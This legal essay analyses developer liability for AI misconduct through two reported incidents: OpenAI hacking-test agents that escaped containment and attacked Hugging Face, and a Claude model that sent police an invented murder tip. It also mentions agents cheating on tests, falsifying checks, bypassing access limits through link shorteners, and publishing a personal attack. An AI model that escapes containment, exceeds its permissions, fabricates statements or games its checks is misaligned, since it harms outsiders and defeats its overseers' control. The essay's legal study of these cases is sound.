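In a hypothetical example, isolating the hacking test completely from the internet would have cost OpenAI $2 million in engineering and delay, and the possible harm to outsiders was $50 million. Reasonable care would require isolation if the chance of that harm was above 4%, the point at which the expected harm equals the cost of isolation. At 10%, the expected harm would be $5 million, so OpenAI should have isolated the test. At 2%, it would be $1 million, so OpenAI could reasonably have gone ahead without isolation.

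Nobody can observe such a probability directly, so the two sides would have to argue from past events. This is easier if they separate the chance that agents escape from the chance that escaped agents do serious harm. Suppose one escape in five does serious harm. A developer that had never seen an escape might estimate the chance of an escape at 10%. After several escapes in two months, an estimate of 50% would be easier to defend.

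| | Chance of an escape | Chance that an escape does serious harm | Probability of the harm | Expected harm | Did care require $2 million of isolation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier escapes | 10% | 20% | 2% | $1 million | No |
| Several earlier escapes | 50% | 20% | 10% | $5 million | Yes |

The cost of isolation and the size of the possible harm are the same in both rows. Only the record of earlier incidents differs, which reverses the result, so the incidents of May, June and early July would probably decide a negligence claim. OpenAI's staff already knew of several of them when the company restarted the tests on 7 July.

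OpenAI would dispute both parts of the estimate. It knew of no serious harm to outsiders from the earlier escapes, so one in five may be far too high. Before restarting the tests, it had also blocked the weak points it found, which should have made another escape less likely. Hugging Face could answer that blocking known weak points reveals little about unknown ones, and that the agents were communicating again within a day. A company is also responsible for what it would have discovered if it had been careful. After the first escape, a careful company might have searched its records and found that agents had used an exposed Hugging Face credential in May.

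Hugging Face can also choose which missing precaution to base its claim on, including an inexpensive one. Suppose that assigning engineers to watch the restarted tests around the clock for a week would have cost $200,000 and caught half of all harmful escapes. Even at the lower probability of 2%, this would have prevented $500,000 of expected harm. OpenAI could therefore lose the case even if the court accepts its argument about isolation.

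A real trial would be much less precise. California jury instructions refer to a "reasonably careful" person rather than B, P and L, and the parties seldom have reliable figures. Jurors also know that the attack happened, which makes it look more likely than it may have seemed on 7 July. Monroy warns companies in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* that jurors may treat an AI system's unexpected conduct as foreseeable and as evidence of inadequate safeguards.

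### Industry custom and the company's own rules

Courts often compare a defendant with others in its industry. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts generally treat a failure to follow safety standards, customs and best practices as strong evidence of negligence. Following custom is evidence of care, but not a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand held the owners of two tugs liable for losing barges in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tugs carried such radios at the time, but Hand reasoned that an entire industry can lag behind what reasonable care requires.

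OpenAI's public response to the Attorney General, that every major laboratory has identified the same challenge, would therefore be of limited use. Evidence that other developers contained their hacking tests in much the same way would help OpenAI. But if those developers had also seen their agents escape, the danger was better known and OpenAI had more reason to guard against it. Industry custom is also weaker evidence of reasonable care when it comes from a few companies racing one another. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that one company's irresponsible practices can reduce its competitors' incentive to be careful.

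California courts also admit a defendant's own safety rules as evidence of what reasonable care required, though the rules don't set the standard. The California Attorney General already accuses OpenAI of breaking its internal rules. A jury could infer from such a rule that OpenAI thought the precaution it required was necessary and practical. OpenAI could reply that its rules went beyond what the law required, and that companies will write weaker policies if courts use strict ones as evidence against them.

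Breaking a safety statute is more serious, because courts often treat it as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, which, as Ramakrishnan notes, include a model carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The July attack on Hugging Face seems to fit that description, but it fell far below the Act's thresholds of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident. Breaking a statute is evidence of negligence only for the kind of harm the statute was meant to prevent. The Act would be more useful to Hugging Face as proof that people had foreseen attacks of this kind.

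Under California's rules of evidence, a claimant generally cannot use later improvements, such as the restrictions OpenAI introduced after the attack, to prove earlier carelessness. Otherwise, companies might hesitate to make improvements. Hugging Face could still mention the restrictions if OpenAI claimed they had not been feasible.

### Factual cause

Hugging Face has to show that the precaution would probably have made a difference. The decision to restart the tests on 7 July is the easiest breach to connect to the attack, because agents that were not running could not have attacked anyone the following week. OpenAI might answer that it would have restarted the tests eventually, so a short pause would only have postponed the attack. Hugging Face would then need evidence that a careful company would have used the pause to find the remaining weaknesses.

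The argument that OpenAI should have monitored better is also promising. The attack lasted two and a half days, so an alert on the first day could have prevented much of the damage. OpenAI's staff let the hacking test continue after an alert in late June, but OpenAI could hardly defend itself by arguing that they would have done the same again.

Blaming the training would be much harder. OpenAI thinks only that the cheating it had reinforced in training may have made such behaviour more likely, which is not enough when the claimant must show that a link is more likely than not. Developers could also argue that nobody can trace a particular decision back through the model. Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, notes that AI companies often claim not to know how an algorithm reached a harmful decision.

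Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, argues that courts can still apply ordinary tort law despite this opacity. Herbosch criticises "technological exceptionalism", the assumption that AI is so unusual that it needs a new legal framework. For example, a spam filter learns its rules from examples of wanted and unwanted email, and its developer cannot predict how it will classify every message, but a court can still examine whether the developer trained and tested it carefully. Herbosch compares the problem of causation to medical malpractice, where it is often uncertain whether better treatment would have saved the patient. Judges and juries have long decided such cases with the help of expert evidence.

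Claimants can also lose on this comparison if the harm would probably have happened anyway. In *Herskovits v. Group Health* (1983), doctors had failed to diagnose a man's lung cancer, which reduced his chance of surviving five years from 39% to 25%. He would probably have died either way. Washington's Supreme Court let the claim go to a jury, but California's courts have refused to compensate patients for a lost chance of this kind. If careless training raised the probability of an attack from 30% to 50%, a California court could well find that Hugging Face had not proved causation.

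Hugging Face can avoid most of this difficulty by suing over containment rather than training. It would then need evidence of what OpenAI's staff knew and decided in early July, but it would not have to explain why the model behaved as it did. Herbosch's argument is most convincing for claims of this kind and less convincing for claims about training, especially since Herbosch limits it to "weak" AI, meaning systems that perform specific tasks and lack general intelligence. General-purpose agents don't fit that description well.

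### What the developer must foresee

OpenAI called the attack unprecedented, according to City & State PA (2026). A group of state attorneys general used the same word in a letter condemning the attack, and OpenAI could quote that letter in its defence. Ramakrishnan describes the attack as the first known case of a misaligned model escaping from a leading AI company and causing trouble outside it. If liability required OpenAI to have foreseen exactly what its agents would do, OpenAI would almost certainly win, because nobody seems to have predicted that hundreds of agents would organise themselves and attack a particular company for clues about an automated scorer.

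The law does not require that much foresight. In *Bigbee v. Pacific Telephone* (1983), a drunk driver hit a man in a telephone booth near a busy Los Angeles road. The companies responsible for the booth argued that they could not have foreseen the crash. California's Supreme Court held that a defendant only has to foresee the general character of the event or harm, not its precise nature or how it comes about, and left it to a jury to decide whether the crash was foreseeable. A car had already hit an earlier booth at the same place, so the companies had some warning.

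At the other extreme, a court could hold that a developer need foresee only that its system might behave in an uncontrolled way. This would make the requirement almost meaningless, because every developer knows that its models sometimes misbehave. Courts also look for a link between the harm and the risk that made the conduct careless, and this approach would ignore it. If a hunter hands a loaded gun to a child, who drops it on somebody's foot and breaks a toe, the hunter was careless because the child might shoot someone. The hunter is not liable for the broken toe, since an unloaded gun would have broken it too.

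Between these extremes, a court would probably require OpenAI to have foreseen unauthorised access to outsiders' computers. Hugging Face should be able to prove that, because OpenAI was deliberately testing how well the agents could break into software. The Attorney General alleges that OpenAI has warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues published a hypothetical case in which a model's computer worm escapes from a developer's test and damages millions of machines. They concluded that the developer could be liable. This evidence does not show that OpenAI's staff expected the July attack, but it makes it difficult to argue that a careful developer could not have foreseen a similar attack.

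The claimant's argument would be harder to make if the agents had been taking an accounting test and had broken into another company's computers to find the answers. Nothing about accounting suggests hacking, so the claimant would have to rely on general evidence of how agents behave, such as the May 2026 METR report that Ramakrishnan cites. AI companies told METR that they had seen models get around constraints, falsify checks on their work and take reckless measures to complete difficult tasks. As such evidence accumulates, a developer could find it harder to argue that a break-in by an accounting agent was unforeseeable.

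Courts have considerable freedom in how they describe the harm. It was easy to foresee if described as "unauthorised access", but not if described as "a coordinated attack by 700 agents". Van der Merwe and colleagues call foreseeability a "somewhat nebulous and pliable concept", and note that judges sometimes call an injury unforeseeable because they think liability would be unfair.

### When an intervening act breaks the chain

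A careless defendant may escape liability if someone else's later act was the more immediate cause of the harm. Such an act generally breaks the chain of causation if it was unforeseeable, but not if the risk of that act is what made the defendant's conduct careless.

In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station offered cash to the first listener to reach a disc jockey who was driving around the city. Two teenagers raced after him and forced another driver off the road, killing him. The station had not told anyone to speed, and the teenagers chose to do so. California's Supreme Court still upheld a verdict against the station, because its contest had made reckless driving foreseeable. OpenAI likewise set a goal and rewarded success. It also accidentally gave some agents tasks they could not complete honestly.

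OpenAI might argue that its agents' choice was an intervening act. The agents made plans, recognised that attacking Hugging Face was out of scope and did it anyway. If employees of another company had done this, a court might well have blamed them instead of OpenAI. But courts shift blame to a later actor partly because that actor can be held liable for the harm, and an AI agent cannot. An animal is a better comparison. A farmer who leaves a gate open cannot avoid liability for a crash on the ground that the bull chose to walk onto the road.

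In California, section 1714.46 of the Civil Code should bar OpenAI from making this argument. In a state without such a statute, a court could treat the agents' choice as an intervening act, but OpenAI would still have to show that the choice was unforeseeable. The evidence about earlier escapes would be just as damaging to OpenAI there.

People also contributed to the attack by leaving login credentials exposed and Hugging Face's platform vulnerable. These failings probably don't break the chain of causation, because a test of hacking ability endangers outsiders precisely when their security is imperfect. But they could reduce the damages, because California juries divide responsibility by percentage. If a jury put 20% of the blame on Hugging Face, Hugging Face would recover 20% less.

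### Damage

Hugging Face presumably spent money investigating the attack, cleaning its servers and replacing credentials. OpenAI's best argument may be that these costs are pure economic loss, meaning financial loss that does not follow from bodily injury to the claimant or damage to its property. Claimants can seldom recover such loss in negligence. OpenAI could point out that the agents broke no equipment and that their change to a private code repository never reached the live service.

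OpenAI could cite *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), in which a former employee emailed thousands of Intel's staff. California's Supreme Court held that the emails were not a trespass to Intel's computers because they neither damaged the computers nor impaired how they worked. Hugging Face can fairly easily distinguish that case, because Hamidi used an email system to deliver emails, whereas the agents ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers, gained administrator-level access and altered stored code. A court that treats a compromised server as damaged property would allow Hugging Face's claim. The user whose private file the agents took would have more difficulty, unless the disclosure led to a measurable loss.

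On the public evidence, Hugging Face has a strong case on duty, a good one on breach and causation, and a less certain one on damage.

### Ramakrishnan's case for negligence

Ramakrishnan gives a qualified defence of negligence as the main cause of action against developers of foundation models, though many scholars would replace it with strict liability, product liability or vicarious liability. One advantage of negligence is that it covers more situations. Product liability generally applies only to products that a business sells or distributes, and the model mainly responsible for the July attack was an internal one that OpenAI never meant to release. Negligence also covers a developer that carelessly lets someone steal its model, or that gives the model away.

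Ramakrishnan's other main argument is that strict liability can discourage developers from providing information that benefits people who are not their customers. Suppose a developer is deciding how freely its model should discuss safe doses of a common medicine. Under strict liability, it must pay whenever a user misuses an answer to harm themselves, so it has a reason to withhold information that would help many others. Under negligence, it pays only if its decision to provide the information was unjustified. Defenders of strict liability, such as the economist Steven Shavell, reply that governments could subsidise activities that benefit outsiders. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy would not change the developer's incentive to suppress particular answers, and that a subsidy precise enough to do so would be very hard to design.

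This argument is more persuasive for released models than for the July attack. A cautious chatbot may deprive millions of people of useful answers, but the public loses much less when a developer isolates a hacking test or delays it for a week.

Ramakrishnan qualifies the defence because he thinks existing negligence law has two serious gaps. One is that a developer whose careless testing lets a sales agent defraud customers may owe those customers no duty of care, because their loss is purely economic. Ramakrishnan wants courts to recognise a duty to take care not to create and release agents that commit acts that would be intentional torts or crimes if a human committed them. Breaking into a company's servers would qualify, so this duty could save Hugging Face's claim if a court classified its loss as purely economic. The court would also have to extend the duty to developers that lose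 control of an agent during testing, because OpenAI never released the main model.

The other gap is in proof, because an injured person may have to pay for a long investigation to find out what a developer did wrong, even when the system's behaviour was outrageous. Ramakrishnan proposes a "behavioral malfunction doctrine", based on the old rule of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"). In the classic English case, a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a passer-by. The court let him recover damages without showing exactly what the warehouse staff had done, because barrels do not normally fall out of windows unless someone has been careless.

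Under Ramakrishnan's proposal, a claimant who shows that a model clearly malfunctioned could take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. Courts could define a malfunction as conduct that would be a crime or intentional tort if a human did it, conduct that violates society's clear safety expectations, or conduct that goes against the developer's specific intentions. A model pursuing an aim its developer did not intend would closely fit the last definition. A stronger version of the proposal would require the developer to prove that it had been careful.

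The proposal depends on the idea that a serious malfunction usually indicates negligence. That is reasonable for a chatbot that urges a child to commit suicide, because ordinary testing should reveal such a tendency. It is less clear for AI agents that cheat, as leading agents did in more than half of the *BAITBENCH* runs. If agents from every developer behave this way, the behaviour alone is poor evidence that one developer was less careful than the rest. An escape from a test environment is better evidence, because keeping agents contained depends more on ordinary engineering and supervision.

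### When nobody was careless

A developer can take every reasonable precaution and still produce a system with an unintended aim. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk to third parties. Using the invented figures, suppose fifty developers each run a hacking test with a 2% chance of causing $50 million of harm, and none of them spends $2 million on isolation. On average, one test will lead to an attack. By Hand's formula all fifty developers acted reasonably, because together they saved $100 million and caused $50 million of harm, so the company that suffers the attack gets no compensation.

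Hugging Face could have been in that position if the same attack had happened in early May, before OpenAI's staff had noticed any escape. The damage would have been the same, but the evidence of breach would have been far weaker. Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine would help a claimant get such a case to a jury, but the developer could still win by proving that it had taken reasonable care. To compensate every victim, the law would have to make developers pay even when they had taken reasonable care.

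The gap should narrow for each kind of behaviour, because after every published incident a careful developer must assume that the behaviour is more likely to happen again. After July 2026, no company that tests hacking agents can plausibly call an escape unforeseeable. The first victims of each new kind of behaviour are the most likely to go uncompensated, and there may be many of them if models continue to change quickly.

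Negligence can also discourage developers from looking for and recording incidents. Hugging Face's best evidence would come from OpenAI's technical report, and a developer that looks less carefully for incidents will have fewer to explain in court. A court can ask what the developer should have discovered, but that is harder to prove than what it wrote down. Ramakrishnan regards this as a serious limitation of tort law in general, because the public relies heavily on AI companies to find and disclose the dangers of their own models. Ramakrishnan therefore wants government bodies or neutral experts to have the power to check, before any harm occurs, that developers are investigating those dangers properly.

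## A false tip to the police from Anthropic's models: vicarious liability

If courts treated AI systems like employees, a person harmed by a system pursuing an unintended aim could hold its developer vicariously liable without proving that the developer was negligent. In July 2026, a model developed by Anthropic sent the police a false tip about a murder. The tip did little damage, but it is a good test of the comparison because a human employee could easily have done the same thing.

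### What the model did

In an automated test, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, a model it sells to businesses and software developers, make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and perform them. On 18 July the model reached a page about an unsolved homicide that included a police tip form. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" in the area at the time. The page contained no description of the killer, and the model had seen nobody. Anthropic's instructions barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving out personal data or submitting anything destructive, but did not forbid submitting forms.

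Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on 28 September. Anthropic disclosed it on 9 October, 83 days after the model sent it. The Philadelphia police called the delay "unacceptable". Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that a White House task force on AI then warned AI companies that it would not tolerate delayed notification.

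Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed the tip along with three other kinds of behaviour. Claude models had also run commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits in their own browsing tool. Anthropic considers the impact of all these cases minimal. It doesn't name the organisations involved, partly at their request, but the police identified the site as PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

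Accounts differ on what happened to the tip. Bot Mutiny reports that the police said it was flagged as spam and never passed on for investigation. Novaknown reports that the tip entered police records and that only the notification email went to spam. No detective acted on it in either account.

It is also unclear why the model invented a witness. Perhaps it was completing its task, since filling in a form is an obvious thing to do on a page that has one. In an assessment of some earlier cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic used "recklessness" to mean a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task, and that description would fit the tip too. If the law treated the model as an employee, its motive would matter a great deal in court.

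### If an employee had sent the tip

Suppose Anthropic had paid a human tester to do the same work, and the tester had invented the same sighting. To hold Anthropic vicariously liable, a claimant would have to show that the tester was an employee, committed a tort, and did so within the scope of employment.

In American law, someone is a company's employee if the company controls, or has the right to control, how they do the work. A tester who follows Anthropic's written instructions on Anthropic's computers would easily qualify. A plumber hired to fix a tap is usually an independent contractor, because the customer leaves the method to the plumber. The customer ordinarily does not have to pay for an independent contractor's torts.

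Proving a tort would be harder. Pennsylvania makes it a crime to pretend to give the police information about an offence when you know you have none. But a crime is not automatically a tort, and here nobody seems to have suffered an injury that tort law compensates. The tip named no suspect and led to no arrest. The police may have spent some time on it, but American courts generally do not let public bodies charge wrongdoers for ordinary public services. In *City of Flagstaff v. Atchison, Topeka & Santa Fe Railway* (1983), for example, a federal appeals court refused to make a railway pay for the emergency measures a city took after a derailment. Anthropic would therefore probably owe nothing on the actual facts, even if a human had sent the tip.

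The result could change if the tip had described a real man who lived on that street, and the police had arrested him and held him for two days. In many states, a person who knowingly gives the police false information that leads to a wrongful arrest can be liable for false imprisonment or malicious prosecution. The arrested man could sue the tester. If the tester had acted within the scope of employment, the man could also sue Anthropic, even if it had chosen and supervised its staff carefully.

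This route could matter a great deal to him, because a negligence claim might not help. Ramakrishnan points out that common-law courts mostly recognise no duty to take care not to cause a false imprisonment, and protect people's liberty only against deliberate interference. If Anthropic had tested its models carelessly but nobody there had meant to get anyone arrested, the man could have lost two days of freedom and have no negligence claim for it.

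Anthropic's instruction against submitting anything destructive would not by itself defeat the vicarious claim. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a bus company had ordered its drivers not to race or obstruct rival buses. One driver pulled across the path of a rival bus anyway and overturned it. The English court held that the company could be liable because the driver was doing his job, even though he did it in a way the company had forbidden. If a prohibition were enough, every employer could escape liability by forbidding its employees to commit torts.

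### Three tests for the scope of employment

Courts disagree about how far an employee can stray before the employer stops being responsible. Many American courts look at the employee's purpose. Section 7.07 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, places employees outside the scope of employment if they go off on a course of their own without meaning to serve "any purpose of the employer". An employee who acts partly for the employer stays within the scope. This would include a tester who invented the sighting to get through the day's list of web pages, but not one who did so only to take revenge on a neighbour.

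Other courts consider whether the harm was a characteristic risk of the employer's enterprise. In *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968), a Coast Guard sailor returned drunk from shore leave to his ship, which was being repaired in a floating drydock. For no apparent reason, he turned some wheels that let water into the dock, and both the dock and the ship partly sank. Judge Henry Friendly accepted that the sailor had not been trying to serve the Coast Guard, but held the government liable because sailors sometimes come back from shore leave drunk, which makes this kind of damage around the ship a risk of running one. Friendly added that the government would not have been liable if the sailor had set fire to the bar where he had been drinking.

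English courts look for a close connection between the wrong and the work the employer authorised the employee to do. In *Lister v Hesley Hall* (2001), the House of Lords held a company liable when the warden of its boarding house sexually abused boys there. The abuse did not serve the company's purposes, but the company had entrusted the boys' care to the warden. In *WM Morrison Supermarkets v Various Claimants* (2020), an auditor with a grudge against his employer published the payroll data of nearly 100,000 colleagues. His job had given him access to the data, but the Supreme Court held that the company was not vicariously liable because he was pursuing a personal vendetta.

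To apply these tests to AI, suppose a court has agreed to treat a system as its developer's employee. Ramakrishnan imagines an AI agent that is tasked with buying party supplies and defrauds a stranger in an unrelated exchange. By contrast, another agent might cheat in order to do its task, for example by telling a shop that the party is for a children's hospital to get a discount.

| Test | The agent lies to the shop to buy the supplies cheaply | The agent defrauds a stranger for an unrelated aim |
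|---|---|---|
| Purpose to serve the employer | Within scope, because the lie helped with the purchase | Outside scope |
| Risk characteristic of the enterprise | Within scope | Probably within scope, if such systems are known to develop aims of their own |
| Close connection with authorised work | Within scope, because the lie was part of the buying | Probably outside scope, unless the agent's role gave it power over the stranger |

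All three tests would probably cover the false tip. The model's job was to think of tasks and perform them on web pages, and it did so by filling in a form. A claimant could show under *Bushey* that sending a model to random live websites carries a characteristic risk that it will submit something false.

The tests give different results mainly for the agent that pursues an unrelated aim. *Bushey* offers a good argument for holding its developer liable, because unintended aims are at least as characteristic of AI development as drunkenness is of sailors, and developers regularly publish reports about them. But if every harmful thing a model does counts as a characteristic risk of making models, the scope of employment no longer limits the developer's liability. A court could try to set a limit similar to Friendly's bar example by excluding harm that any ordinary software could have caused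 just as easily.

Pennsylvania's courts generally use the purpose test, while California's use a broader test closer to the one in *Bushey*. If the model had accused the arrested man for reasons unrelated to its task, his claim might depend on whether the court applied the law of Pennsylvania, where the police arrested him, or of California, where Anthropic has its headquarters.

### How a worse system can reduce liability

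If the developer is treated as the employer, the purpose test can perversely expose it to less vicarious liability for a more misaligned system. The developer whose agent lied to the shop would have to pay for the shop's loss, but the developer whose agent defrauded a stranger would not have to pay for the stranger's, even though that agent departed much further from anything its developer or user wanted.

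For human employees, the distinction makes some sense. People have private lives and quarrels before anyone hires them, and it seems unfair to hold an employer liable for a feud that has nothing to do with the job. The victim can also sue the employee. Neither reason applies to an AI system, which has no money and gets most of its tendencies from the developer's training. Ramakrishnan argues similarly for a wider duty of care, because a developer has made the agent that commits the fraud, while an employer has only hired one.

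The legal test would also encourage developers to argue in court that their own products were badly misaligned. Anthropic, for example, would be better off if the model had accused the man out of strange hostility than if it had done so to finish the test. The developer would hold most of the evidence about why the model acted, such as training records and logs of its reasoning. A claimant in California could object that section 1714.46 of the Civil Code forbids the misalignment argument, but the developer could reply that the claimant has to prove the model acted within the scope of employment.

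Courts infer an employee's purpose mostly from what the employee did and how it related to the job. A court could do the same with an AI agent's instructions and actions. It may be unclear what serving the employer means for a system trained with rewards, since one could say that such a system acts only to raise its own score. But employees also work for their wages, and courts don't conclude from this that employees never serve their employers.

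The developer of the more misaligned system could still be directly liable for its own carelessness, and a bizarre departure from the task might help to prove it. But vicarious liability is most useful to claimants who cannot succeed in negligence, such as the arrested man. Under the purpose test, he would lose his vicarious liability claim when the model's behaviour was hardest to explain.

### The missing wrong

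All this assumes that the model can commit a tort, but an AI system has no legal duty to tell the police the truth, so it cannot breach one. If the model committed no wrong, Anthropic cannot be vicariously liable. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce saw this obstacle in English law. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston whom Stanciuc quotes, warns that an AI agent could do something that would be a crime if a person did it, and that current law might hold nobody liable.

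An employer can be vicariously liable for an employee's wrongful act even when the victim cannot sue the employee. In *Schubert v. August Schubert Wagon Company* (1928), a husband had injured his wife while driving for his employer. New York law at the time did not let a wife sue her husband, but Judge Benjamin Cardozo held that she could sue the employer because the husband's driving was still wrongful. The difficulty with an AI system is that the law has never imposed a duty on it, so its act is not legally wrongful as the husband's driving was.

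One way around the problem is to attribute the system's acts to the developer, rather than a wrong committed by the system. Sending the tip would then count as something Anthropic did, much as Gervais and Nay propose. Some English judges once explained vicarious liability in this way, but the House of Lords rejected that explanation in the 1950s. Attributing the act to Anthropic would also not supply the knowledge that some torts require, because nobody at Anthropic knew that the tip was false.

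Lior's *AI Entities as AI Agents* (2020) uses an analogy to employment to avoid this problem. Under this group of proposals, as Ramakrishnan describes it, users and developers would be vicariously liable whenever an AI system did something that would be a tort if the system were a legal person. The court would imagine that a person had sent the tip and ask whether that person would have committed a tort. The system would not need rights, duties or a bank account. The usual reasons for making employers pay also apply fairly well to developers, who profit from what their systems do and can influence how they behave. But a court that adopted the analogy would be creating a new kind of liability, and might prefer to leave that decision to the legislature.

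In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that current AI systems do not have intentions in the way people do. If liability depended on intention, a company could avoid it by using software for work it would otherwise give to a person. They propose objective standards, under which a court looks at conduct and its foreseeable effects instead of what the actor had in mind. Contract law already works largely this way. A person who says "I accept" is generally bound even if they privately meant to refuse.

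Under an objective standard, a court would not need to decide whether Claude Haiku 4.5 knew anything. The court could treat the tip as a knowing falsehood because a reasonable reader would take it as a witness's statement, and no witness existed.

Ramakrishnan thinks worries about intention are misplaced. In his view, an AI agent that can pursue ends in service of its goals can have an intention in the sense the law needs, whether or not it is conscious. If a model hired a hitman, he sees little difficulty in treating that as equivalent to an intentional tort.

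Neither argument supplies the missing duty. Courts use objective standards to judge an actor that the law already binds. Ayres and Balkin address this by placing responsibility on the people and companies that design and use the systems. Their approach is therefore close to direct liability, since the developer or user must take steps to reduce the risks that the software creates. To impose true vicarious liability, a court would still have to accept Lior's analogy or a similar one.

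### Autonomous drift as a frolic

Yao uses the doctrine of "frolic and detour" to decide when an AI system has acted outside its job. Under this doctrine, an employer is liable for a delivery driver's crash on a detour, such as going a few streets out of the way for a coffee, but not on a frolic, such as taking the van to another city to visit a friend.

Yao's equivalent of a frolic is "autonomous drift", in which the system replaces the user's objective with another. A court would look for drift in the interaction log, which records instructions, intermediate goals and actions. The system has drifted if no chain of steps connects the harmful act to the user's objective, or if it adopted a new final aim without putting it to the user. Otherwise, it has only chosen an unauthorised means. The severity of the harm does not determine whether the system drifted, though Yao would require a system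 to ask for confirmation before taking any high-risk step.

In a case of drift, Yao would release the user from vicarious liability and make the developer strictly liable for a defective product. The defect is that the system could abandon the user's plan without checking with anyone. This avoids the perverse result of the purpose test, because a system that departs completely from its task exposes its developer to more liability.

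A single incident can start in one category and end in the other. In February 2026, a software maintainer reported that an autonomous coding agent had published a personal attack after the maintainer rejected its code. The agent's operator had reportedly told it to find bugs, propose fixes, respond to comments and write a blog, and had not reviewed the post. Yao considers the agent's initial work authorised, but sees something closer to drift when it responded to criticism of its code by attacking a person. Someone else could reasonably argue that blogging about the rejected code was part of the agent's job, which it did maliciously.

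The false tip is easier to classify. Anthropic set the objective of performing tasks on web pages, and only a few steps led from that objective to the form. Under Yao's approach, the tip was an unauthorised means of pursuing the objective rather than drift from it. A statement to the police can affect other people and have legal consequences, so the model also crossed a high-risk boundary without confirmation.

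Yao compares a system that uses unauthorised means to an independent contractor. The user chooses the goal and the system chooses the method, so the user should not automatically be liable for the method. Responsibility should usually fall on the developer or deployer that gave the system dangerous abilities without adequate limits. This comparison conflicts with Lior's analogy, because companies are generally not vicariously liable for independent contractors. Yao's argument also depends on the user and developer being separate parties, which they were not in Anthropic's test.

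Product liability might not make Anthropic liable either, because it generally does not cover a developer's internal use of its model, and Anthropic was running Claude Haiku 4.5 itself when the model sent the tip. If the model had drifted during this test, Yao's approach would have released Anthropic from liability as the user without clearly making it liable as the developer.

### What standard should an artificial employee meet?

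Ramakrishnan's main objection to vicarious liability is that negligence by the system itself can be hard to judge. A human employee is negligent if they take less care than a reasonable person would, but a court can't easily make that comparison when a model produces a medical diagnosis without any reasoning to examine. One suggestion is to compare the model's error rate with that of competent human doctors, but Ramakrishnan argues that this becomes circular once most doctors use the model.

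For example, suppose doctors working alone misdiagnose a disease in 10% of cases, and a cheap, fast model does so in 12%. If 95% of doctors come to rely on the model, the profession's average error rate rises to 11.9% (0.95 × 12% + 0.05 × 10%). The model is now only 0.1 percentage points worse than the professional average, although it has not improved. If all doctors used it, it would meet the standard exactly.

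A court could avoid this by keeping the old figure of 10% as the standard, but for many tasks no human figure exists. Ramakrishnan's example is a general-purpose assistant that runs a house, malfunctions and burns it down. No human profession does that job. A court could instead compare the assistant with other AI systems that have the same basic design, the same computing power or the same kind of work, but Ramakrishnan sees no principled way to choose among these criteria.

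Judging the model can also distract a court from what the developer did. In another of Ramakrishnan's examples, a user asks a model whether a mushroom is edible, and the model wrongly answers yes. If the model made up the answer, a court might call it negligent. If it took the answer from an unreliable database the developer supplied, the court would have to decide whether the model should have trusted its own developer. Ramakrishnan thinks it would be absurd for the developer's liability to depend on whether the model was negligent, since the user ate the same poisonous mushroom in both cases.

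Adding vicarious liability to ordinary negligence would still leave some distortions in a developer's incentives. Suppose a developer wants to stop criminals from using its model for hacking. It can train the model to refuse suspicious requests, or have staff verify users' identities before giving them access to a model that refuses less. If the developer must pay for the model's carelessness, it has a reason to prefer the training even when the identity checks would prevent at least as much harm.

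These are strong objections to making developers liable for their models' negligence, but they are much weaker against liability for conduct that would be an intentional tort if a person did it, as Ramakrishnan partly accepts. A court doesn't need an error rate to decide that nobody should invent a witness to a murder. He also acknowledges that vicarious liability could close serious gaps in negligence law, such as those for fraud and false imprisonment. In one of his examples, a shop's "detention bot" locks in an innocent customer as a suspected thief. The customer could recover damages if the developer were liable for the bot as an employer is for a security guard.

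Ramakrishnan would still rather close these gaps by widening the developer's duty of care. A wider duty could also cover companies that tested the model badly or supplied poor training data, which don't look like the model's employer. But it would leave the arrested man without compensation if everyone had been careful. Vicarious liability limited to conduct that would be an intentional tort would compensate him and avoid most of the problem of setting a standard. Legislators or courts would still have to choose a test for scope, and the purpose test would be a poor choice.

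### Who the employer would be

Anthropic was both the developer and the deployer in its own test, so it would clearly be the employer. In ordinary use, a business such as a bank or a shop gives the model its work, and the developer may know nothing about the task. Stanciuc says it is unclear whether the developer or the business would be to blame.

Courts have faced a similar question when one company lends an employee to another. In *Mersey Docks and Harbour Board v Coggins & Griffith* (1947), a harbour authority hired out a crane with its driver to a firm that was loading a ship, and the driver negligently injured a man. Although the contract described the driver as the firm's employee, the House of Lords held the harbour authority liable, because the firm could tell the driver what to lift but not how to work the crane.

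A deployer usually has similarly limited control. It can tell a model what to do, but the developer's training largely determines how the model does it. This suggests that the developer should count as the employer when a model cheats. The case for treating the deployer as the employer is stronger if it wrote the model's standing instructions or let the model publish statements that nobody had checked. English courts have accepted since 2005 that two companies can both be vicariously liable for the same employee when they share control. Under the Restatement, liability tends to fall on whichever employer was better placed to prevent the injury. The agent's authority determines a separate question, whether it could bind the deployer to a contract.

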